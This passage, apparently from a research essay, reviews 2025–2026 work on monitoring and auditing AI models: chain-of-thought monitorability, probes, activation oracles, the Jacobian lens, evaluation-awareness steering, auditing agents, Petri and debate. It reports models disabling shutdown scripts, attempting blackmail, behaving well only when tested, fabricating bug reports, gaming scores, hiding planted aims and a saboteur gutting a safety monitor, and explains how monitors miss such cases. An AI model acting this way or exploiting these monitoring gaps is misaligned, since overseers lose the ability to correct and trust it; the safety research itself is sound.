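OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges the fall in monitorability but says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the evidence comes from a simulation of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, in which a monitor found serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with its predecessor. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought. This raises the Lance Armstrong problem again, because Astra may have behaved better or its reasoning may have revealed less.

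Other evidence doesn't have this weakness. In one test on very difficult hacking problems, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an off-limits system in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. So Astra's behaviour probably did improve, but the simulation is a poor measure of how much.

### Why later models may be harder still

Astra also has a new architecture, the looped transformer, which sends activations through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. In the simplified example above, four loops would make 100 layers work like 400, so a calculation of 1,000 steps would have to pass through the text twice instead of nine times.

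OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The critics in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) worried more about the precedent, because other companies could extend the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. OpenAI has published many of its monitorability tests so that other companies can report comparable results, but reporting a decline in monitorability doesn't oblige anyone to stop it.

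In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI traced the change to ordinary ways of improving a model (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning, and so can models with certain new architectures. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. This is a more serious problem than accidental grading, because a company can fix a faulty grader but won't want its models to get worse at predicting text.

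AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* goes further and says that within a year, reading the reasoning very likely won't be adequate for what developers now use it for. That forecast is plausible for shorter tasks but may be too pessimistic for tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

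OpenAI treats monitorability as "a core pillar" of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. When it released Astra, it promised not to accept a further decline in monitorability beyond some limit unless it had new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It had not yet specified the limit.

### How far written reasoning resembles activations

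Karnofsky's argument about internals applies to written reasoning because outcome-based training affects both in much the same way. It changes each only to the extent that this helps the model reach a rewarded answer, so the reasoning can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

But written reasoning is less dependable than activations, though easier to read. A model can skip writing out its reasoning if a task is easy enough, but it can't compute anything without activations. It also uses many of the same weights to write its reasoning and its answers, so a developer who rewards answers for looking harmless may change the reasoning too, even without grading it. And models learn from text that earlier models wrote, so habits of concealment can pass from one model to the next. Activations can contain signs of deception that never appear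 in the text.

This evidence strengthens Karnofsky's assumption that misbehaviour leaves internal traces people can read, at least where a model needs to reason in writing, and strongly supports his warning about training on those traces. If written reasoning counts as internal, the evidence also weakens his claim that a system's internals should reveal its problems when nobody has penalised them, because Astra's reasoning became less revealing, apparently without significant direct penalties. The evidence does little to show whether researchers can find an unintended aim that a model never writes about.

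## 2025 and 2026: internal readings in audits and release decisions

In March 2025, Anthropic ran an "auditing game" to test whether researchers could find a planted aim that a model never writes about. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The organisers trained a language model to believe that reward models, the networks that score answers in place of human judges, have a fixed set of biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to cater to these biases and to hide this from users.

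Teams of auditors then tried to discover the model's objective. Some had black-box access, meaning they could only send it prompts and read its replies. Others had white-box access and could also examine its internals.

A secret preference for chocolate is harmless, but it follows the pattern that worried Karnofsky in 2022, in which a model learns what its judge will reward and doesn't disclose it. The game also eases a problem that held back earlier work on probes, because the organisers know the aim and can tell whether an auditor has found it. But a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

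### Sparse autoencoders lose to a simple probe

Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to such a search, because an auditor doesn't have to decide in advance which features to look for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in them without knowing how well they worked, since nobody has a list of a model's true features to check their results against. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tried them on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's chat models.

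Smith and colleagues trained classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, wording meant to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They then tested the classifiers on new prompts with different jailbreaks and on prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. One classifier was an ordinary probe on all the model's activations. Others could use only a few of an autoencoder's features. They expected the autoencoder-based classifiers to do better on new prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

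Instead, the ordinary probe did better, scoring an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single autoencoder feature could properly separate the training prompts. A classifier using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse, so the autoencoder had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

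The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) showed that simpler methods can also find such flaws.

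A 2026 study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raises a more basic doubt about whether autoencoders find the real features. The researchers built artificial data from known features so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the real features.

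These results matter less for an auditor than they first appear to, because a probe needs labelled examples. Those are easy to collect for harmful prompts but impossible to collect for an aim that nobody knows about. Smith and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them for investigating mysterious behaviour, giving the auditing game as an example.

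### Whether to aim for complete understanding

By December 2025 the DeepMind team, led by Neel Nanda, had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It decided to pick problems that matter for safety, try the simplest methods first, and judge its progress on measurable tasks.

One of its examples used a model's chain of thought instead of its activations. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished them. Sometimes the model disabled the script that would shut it down. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

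Defenders of more ambitious work reply that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will matter. Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before he developed it. If researchers drop every idea that shows no practical benefit within a few weeks, they may never develop the theory they need. The DeepMind team accepts that this might be true but thinks curiosity already draws more than enough people to basic research. Another critic objects that the experiment with harmful prompts tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use few concepts, and that its failure doesn't reveal much about interpretability in general.

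Which side is right depends on what a developer wants to know. For Karnofsky's basic mind-reading, a detector only has to work, so a probe that takes little compute is a success. Advanced mind-reading requires a developer to verify that no unintended aim remains, and no number of detectors for known problems can establish that. The DeepMind team's decision means that one of the leading groups in the field no longer works toward the kind of understanding that advanced mind-reading needs, though the team didn't show that complete understanding is impossible.

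### Suppressing a model's suspicion that it is in a test

In 2025 Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero. The result was less reassuring because the model had also become much better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. An AI would need this ability to behave well only while people are judging it, as in Karnofsky's King Lear analogy. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the internal signs of evaluation awareness, measured misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

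Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, explains the method. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For example, one describes an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the other describes an AI having a conversation. As with the probe for sleeper agents, the difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction $v$, which here stands for being tested. The researchers then subtract a small amount of it from the model's activations $h$ while it works:

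$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and Anthropic used about the highest value that didn't garble the model's output. Since any interference with a network might change its behaviour, it also subtracted directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

They tried four directions related to testing, and one of them had a clear effect on Opus 4.6. The model wrote less often that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by complying with harmful instructions or user requests. Unprompted lying to users and power-seeking increased less. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in three tests of more serious misconduct (sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime and blackmail).

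Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase. Ordinary tests may make the model look safer than it is in real use. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request looks like a test, in which case steering removes a safeguard that would also work in real use. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it shows how an altered model behaves, not how the released model would behave if it treated a situation as real.

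Suppressing evaluation awareness is still a valuable check, because if misbehaviour then appears, the original result was too favourable. Finding no misbehaviour is reassuring only to the extent that the suppression worked.

### Asking one network about another

To find out how much suspicion remained, Anthropic used an activation oracle. This is a copy of a language model that developers have trained to take in activations and describe them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a question with some placeholder symbols in front of it. At each placeholder they add an activation $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own activation $h$:

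$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps only the direction of $v$, and multiplying by $\lVert h \rVert$ scales it to the size of the oracle's own activation, $h$. The oracle then processes the scaled vector along with the rest of the question.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions an assistant had received, such as what tone it should take. Others were questions about whether a text had some property, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to guess the words just before or after those that had produced the activations.

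The researchers then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets, although the oracles had not been trained on activations from such models. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Another model followed coded instructions and hid that it was doing so. The oracle was right about this model 59% of the time, against 52% for the earlier methods.

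The best black-box method was much simpler. The auditor started a user's message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it. Oracles matched or beat this method on two of three secret-keeping tasks, but on the third an auditor would have done better without looking inside the model.

Oracles can also describe how further training has changed a model. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted a model's activations before the training from those after it, and gave the oracle the difference. If the training had taught the model to give risky financial advice, the oracle could identify this even when the activations came from a harmless prompt. It did about as well as an earlier method that needed separate tuning for each task.

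But an oracle's answers are often wrong and, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, it usually gives one even when it has little evidence. It also doesn't show how it arrived at the answer, so the auditor now has two opaque models to deal with instead of one.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a subtler problem, which is that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text without reading anything the model has concluded. For example, if a prompt describes an improbable emergency, an oracle that has recovered the prompt might report that the model suspects a test, because any sensible reader would suspect one, even if the model doesn't. This is a new form of the human simulator problem from the diamond vault example.

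Later researchers have tried to make the readings more reliable or find where they fail. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built for the purpose and asks an oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders, since an oracle may favour the one it read last. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) looks at oracles' blind spots for particular concepts, and compares oracles trained on activations from an ordinary model with those trained on activations from models that keep a word secret.

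### What readings added on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's oracle wrote a free-form description of each activation instead of answering questions. The company sampled 50 pieces of text from each of Opus 4.6's responses in the blackmail test and checked whether the oracle's description of any of them mentioned a test. Steering nearly eliminated the model's written remarks about being tested. It also substantially reduced the internal signs, but they were still fairly common. So the near-zero rate of blackmail doesn't show what the model would do if it thought the scenario was real.

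The level of these internal signs is hard to interpret. Suppose the whole procedure wrongly reports suspicion for 2% of the sampled pieces, and that these errors are independent. A model with no suspicion at all would then count as suspicious in

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

of responses. The drop after steering is therefore better evidence than the level that remained.

Internal readings were more informative about particular incidents. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which suggested that the model was lying about the tool's output.

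Anthropic then used an attribution graph, which traces how features inside a network influence one another and the output. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and this earlier result influenced what it wrote more than the tool's answer did, which suggests a mix-up rather than a plan to deceive. But just after the model wrote the number, the oracle's description included "the assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it expressed doubt that the output was really 491. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't set out to deceive but then recognised that its report was misleading, a distinction no one could have made from the conversation alone.

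Another investigation explained why an early version of the model sometimes replied in a different language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while his mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. Both the oracle and an autoencoder feature showed that the model had guessed he was Russian early in the user's message.

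The most relevant case for Karnofsky's argument involves Jones Foods, a fictional company from a December 2024 study in which researchers told a model to play down concerns about animal welfare. Given a similar prompt, an early version of Opus 4.6 mentioned instructions from Jones Foods that weren't there, though it refused to follow them. The final version gave an ordinary answer that didn't mention the company, but the oracle's descriptions still referred to Jones Foods, and often to December 2024. The model therefore still connected the prompt with the study, even though its answer no longer showed this.

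Anthropic also monitored autoencoder features during training. Features for evaluation awareness were active for relevant reasons in about one in 1,000 reinforcement-learning transcripts. In one of these the model had received an empty database, and in another it had to prove a false theorem. The model usually wrote down its suspicion, so a reader could have found these cases without activations. The features would narrow a search of a million transcripts to about a thousand, and they could help developers find training tasks that need fixing.

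### Reading the words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a different tool, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words. For each layer $\ell$ of the network, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at that layer for position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation at the last layer for the same or a later position. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over positions in a thousand varied texts. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into a score for each word, as the network does at its last layer. The highest-scoring words are those that this activation would, on average, make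 the model more likely to output now or later.

Averaging across texts is important because an activation may promote a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. The average is closer to a concept that the model is ready to mention in its output, whether or not it ever does.

These concepts make up a small part of what the network computes. Typically about 25 of the word directions are active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these directions, the model still wrote fluently but did worse on more complex reasoning. They compare this part of the network to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, which makes a small selection of the brain's information available for speech and deliberate thought. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

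If they are right, an overseer may be able to catch a deliberate scheme without decoding the entire network, because a model that reasons step by step about whether to lie would have to use the part of the network that is easiest to translate into words.

The researchers tried the lens on Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail test. The model works as an assistant with access to a company's email, and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As the model read the messages about the affair, words such as "leverage" and "scandal" appeared in the lens. When it read about the shutdown, "threat" and "survival" appeared. These words appeared before the model had written anything, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared too.

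The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words related to tests and fiction. Afterwards, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 in 180 to 13 in 180, or 7%. The altered model still refused in the large majority of cases, often because it considered blackmail wrong. Its good behaviour therefore depended only partly on recognising the test, but the original result had understated its tendency to blackmail.

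Opus 4.6 had not attempted more blackmail under Anthropic's earlier steering. It may have been a better-behaved model, or the steering may have left more of its suspicion in place. Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem arises again, even with a tool designed to solve it.

The lens also gave useful readings when models did misbehave. Opus 4.6 once failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" before it had written any word related to deception. In another case, the model edited a file to raise a score it was supposed to earn, while the lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic". A reviewer could have caught both cases from the model's actions, but the readings add evidence that the behavior wasn't an honest mistake.

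Single words in these readings can mislead, however. In another case, Opus 4.6 corrected a tool's wrong output without saying so. The word "hiding" appeared in the readings before the tool had returned that output. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the model's instructions, which described its use of tools as private.

### Looking for planted aims on ordinary prompts

Gurnee and colleagues also returned to the model from the auditing game. Some of their prompts, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, touched on its hidden aim, while others, such as "What is 17 times 23?", were unrelated. They applied the lens at the start of each reply, and the words "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 on both kinds of prompt. These words never appeared in a similar model without the planted aim. Neither word appeared when the researchers applied an older version of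 the lens to the model with the aim.

Another test used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had then become misaligned more broadly. Safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in longer coding work. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, half of which included a test for the code to pass, the lens showed words like "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" as the model began its reply. These words were almost absent in a version that had never learned to cheat. Safety training reduced the signal but didn't remove it, as had happened with the misbehaviour.

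This is close to what Karnofsky hoped for in 2022. The signs appeared even when a prompt gave the model no chance to pursue its aim, and a person reading its answer to a simple sum would have had no reason to suspect anything.

But Gurnee and colleagues counted "reward" and "bias" because they already knew the aim involved biased reward models. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen a list of mostly words like "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", and might have overlooked those two. The researchers could also compare each model with a version that lacked the problem. A developer worried about a new model has no version known to be free of unintended aims. Earlier versions can help, but they may have the same aim.

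The lens also has blind spots. It reads only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. The model can do many things without using its workspace, so Gurnee and colleagues warn that it might carry out a well-practised form of misbehaviour without the lens showing anything. People can similarly drive a familiar route without thinking about the turns. An AI that had deceived its judges thousands of times in training might no longer need to deliberate about doing so.

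### Readings that no release depended on

Internal readings explained several of Opus 4.6's behaviours, but Anthropic does not report that any of these readings changed its decision to release the model. The company found increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mostly through other tests, and judged none serious enough to affect the decision. Gurnee and colleagues published their readings of the model five months after its release.

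Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found no extreme misbehaviour in Opus 4.6 but noticed that the model often wrote about being tested. Because of this written reasoning, rather than any reading of the model's activations, Apollo changed its plans and decided not to give a formal assessment. It thought that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without a lot of further work.

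In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic based this mainly on tests of the model's behaviour, monitoring of its training and use, and limits on its ability to cause harm unnoticed. It also argued that earlier models couldn't have kept a coherent harmful goal hidden through so much use, and said it was "further reassured" on this point by a "limited" amount of work on the internals of recent models.

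This fits a remark Karnofsky made to Robert Wiblin in 2025. He thought internal signs alone would hardly convince anyone that an AI system was dangerous if it never misbehaved. People have good reasons to hesitate over the readings available so far, since an oracle may be guessing, a word may have an innocent explanation, and a company that delays a release on such evidence loses money immediately.

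The experiments on evaluation awareness suggest a way to make internal evidence more persuasive. Developers can use a reading to identify what is restraining a model's behaviour, suppress it, and see what the model does. A list containing "fake" and "leverage" is open to interpretation, but 13 attempts at blackmail are much harder to dismiss. Sceptics can still object that the developers altered the model, which is why the controls with unrelated directions matter.

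### How much mind-reading is possible

The table compares the evidence with what Karnofsky's levels require.

| Requirement | Evidence by the end of 2026 | How far researchers have got |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: tell whether a system is deceiving people | Readings accompanied several cases of fabrication and misreporting in Opus 4.6 | Part of the way; nobody knows how much deception the tools miss |
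| Basic: tell whether it has an unintended aim | The lens picked up signs of planted aims on ordinary prompts | Only for planted aims, with the answer known |
| Advanced: understand how its reasoning works | An attribution graph explained one wrong report about a tool | Isolated cases |
| Advanced: verify that no unintended aim remains | Autoencoders lose information, and the lens covers a small part of the network | Nowhere near |

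On this evidence, Karnofsky's 50/50 estimate for basic mind-reading still looks reasonable. Researchers have made more progress than the criticism of sparse autoencoders would suggest, partly because they turned to other tools. But a tool that often detects deception is much less useful than one developers could use to determine whether a particular system is deceptive. Nobody has measured how often these tools miss real deception in a released model, and doing so would require cases of deception confirmed by other means.

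Researchers have also moved a little beyond steering toward what Karnofsky called mind-writing. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "ethical" now appeared in the lens, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed them.

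This result complicates Karnofsky's claim that a system's internals will reveal its problems if nobody has penalised those internals. The lens shows which words a model is disposed to output, and training on a model's outputs can change that. If a developer penalises a model for producing text about deceiving people, the lens may become less likely to show deception, even though nobody has trained on the lens's readings. This is a conjecture, but developers routinely train models on their outputs, so anyone who relies on the lens needs to test whether it happens. Probes and oracles may be less vulnerable because they depend less directly on the words a model tends to output.

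The claim has otherwise held up fairly well. Opus 4.6 stopped mentioning Jones Foods but kept the association, and the model from the auditing game showed signs of its aim while doing arithmetic. Both cases also support Karnofsky's assumption that deception and unintended aims leave internal traces that people can read. Auditing games support his assumption that researchers can check their detectors for planted aims, but the evidence neither supports nor weakens it for aims that arise by accident.

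## 2025 and 2026: AI systems as auditors, and agents that acted together

The auditors in Anthropic's auditing game were people. Skilled human auditors are scarce, and each can investigate a given model only once, because they can't search for a hidden aim they already know. Later in 2025 the company gave the job to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. In 2022 Karnofsky had hoped for AI-assisted audits like these. Researchers can now count how often such audits work by planting flaws in models for the agents to find.

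### AI systems play the auditing game

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents. One, the investigator, chatted with a model, searched its training data and used interpretability tools to work out its hidden aim. It succeeded in 13% of attempts and tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

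That gain is smaller than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 43% of the time. A larger group of investigators should have done better, so either they tended to miss the same things or the step that combined their findings overlooked some correct answers.

Another agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. The last agent looked for anything worrying in hundreds of conversations it held with a model. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to go through many suspicious transcripts to pick them out. Anthropic also warns that it developed the investigator on the same game it used for testing, so the 42% may be too high.

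Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool the company released in October 2025 that lets anyone run such audits. A researcher writes a short description of a situation. One AI system, the auditor, plays the people and simulates the tools in that situation, and another, the judge, scores how the model under test behaved. In one example, an AI that helps a hospital with treatment decisions finds a memo saying that administrators will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. The AI can turn off the administrators' monitoring, and the auditor watches whether it does.

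Anthropic tried 111 of these descriptions on 14 models and found cases of deception and of attempts to undermine oversight. It also found that models reported harmless conduct, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean, to outsiders as wrongdoing. The models seemed to respond partly to how the story was set up, which is a reason for caution about dramatic results from simulations. Anthropic says that the judge can miss subtle misbehaviour and that Petri doesn't replace careful human review.

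According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI company controls it.

A larger test shows how much these audits still miss. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of arguing against AI regulation, and not to confess when asked. An AI investigator with no special tools identified the behaviour about 37% of the time, and the best tools raised this to just over 50%. The investigator could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if one was correct, so a developer who received ten guesses about a new model would still have to find out which,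 if any, was true.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a good tool often didn't help the agent. Some tools reliably produced revealing evidence when the researchers ran them separately, but the agent tried them only a few times, followed false leads, or didn't recognise the behaviour it was looking for when it saw it. The most successful tools had another model write many varied prompts. Tools that read the model's internals helped mainly with easier cases, though one of them, the activation oracle, raised the success rate from 0% to 88% on one group of models that opposed AI regulation.

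### How an average can hide a saboteur

Anthropic relies on Claude models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI agents, which would give a model many opportunities to sabotage the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit would detect such a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditing agent based on Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

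Bowman identified all five correctly. The auditing agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts had nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of notes. He found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a harmless model scores 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour on average, and a saboteur behaves the same way except in 10 of 2,100 transcripts, which score 10. Its average goes up by only

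$$\frac{10 \times (10-2)}{2100} \approx 0.04$$

although any one of those ten transcripts might be enough to stop a release. The harmless models in the experiment also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs' averages stand out less.

The division of labour that worked is close to the one Karnofsky imagined. AI did the searching, which no person could have done in two hours, and a person judged the evidence, which was plain once found. In one transcript, Bowman's audit asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor, and the saboteur got it running again by emptying its lists of warning signs. But nobody had trained these models to hide their sabotage from an auditor, and Treutlein and colleagues say that subtler saboteurs, or ones that recognised the audit, might have escaped detection.

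### AI researchers repair ten kinds of failure

If AI systems can find flaws, they might also fix them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It covers ten failures:

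- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy)
- complying with harmful requests that use a jailbreak
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again. They could read one another's results. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

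$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1, so $c = 0.5$. To combine $n$ tests, the researchers took the geometric mean, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$. Three scores of 0.5 give 0.5, but two scores of 0.9 and one of 0 give 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the model on only the easy tests.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their methods worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures, to spend up to eight hours on a proposal. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the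 researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and learned from the results. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to be partly due to luck. The study does show that AI can search quickly and cheaply among methods when a good test exists. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

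The improvements may also have made the models worse at following instructions. The winning methods all lowered the models' scores for this, by about 10 to 12 points on five of the ten failures. The safeguard against loss of ability used so few test questions that it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so the methods passed it.

Another experiment is closer to Karnofsky's hope that a trusted AI could help align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the model's alignment score in Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive if Petri is a good measure of alignment. But an automated researcher can't work on failures that no test detects, which are the kind behind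 the Lance Armstrong problem.

### Three critics with the same blind spot

Claude models did nearly every job in that study. Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, a second copy checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another copy reviewed suspected cheating. A separate Claude model ran the final audits and judged them. Critics object that evaluators from the same model family may all miss the same things, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence.

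Suppose three critics each miss 20% of the problems in a set of plans. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given problem is

$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

or 0.8%. Now suppose that half of each critic's misses come from one blind spot that all three share. That blind spot covers 10% of all problems, and nobody catches those. On the other 90%, each critic independently misses one problem in nine, which brings its total back to 20%. The share that all three miss is then

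$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101$$

or about 10%, nearly 13 times as many as before. Adding more critics of the same kind hardly helps, because even a hundred of them would still miss the 10% in the shared blind spot. A developer who tested each critic separately would find the same 20% error rate in both cases, and so would have no warning.

The evidence is clearer on favouritism than on blind spots. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models could often recognise text they had written. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models' preference for their own text grew with the ability.

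Anthropic checked for something similar in Petri by having five models from three companies judge the same transcripts. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with those judges about models from other companies. Anthropic calls the evidence slight. The two Claude judges' scores were also the most closely correlated of any pair, which could mean that both were right or that they made the same mistakes.

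Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the older model it used as a judge may have passed on its own biases. It tested whether that judge gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's, and concluded that favouritism had little effect on the scores. But two models with similar training can miss the same flaw even when the text isn't labelled.

The obvious remedy is to use judges from several companies, which Karnofsky's advice on variety would support. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored every transcript. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, suggests that this helps only partly. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the most accurate models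 had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If that continues, critics' errors will become more alike as the critics become more accurate.

A person can supply some of the missing variety, as Bowman did. Objective tests help more, because a broken program fails them no matter who wrote it. The objection is therefore strongest when critics judge motives or long-term consequences and nobody can check their verdicts.

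### When the supervisor is weaker

Most of these auditors were at least as capable as the models they examined, but Karnofsky's hope has to work for systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Debate was the main theoretical answer to this problem, but it had no good defence against obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that an honest opponent can't find.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives each a probability instead of having to say which of them is false. Alice can beat him only by showing that an estimate is too high or too low.

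Take the 600-digit number that Alice says is prime. Suppose she divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows the number isn't prime but can't find the divisor, so he gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the chance that they are all true is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

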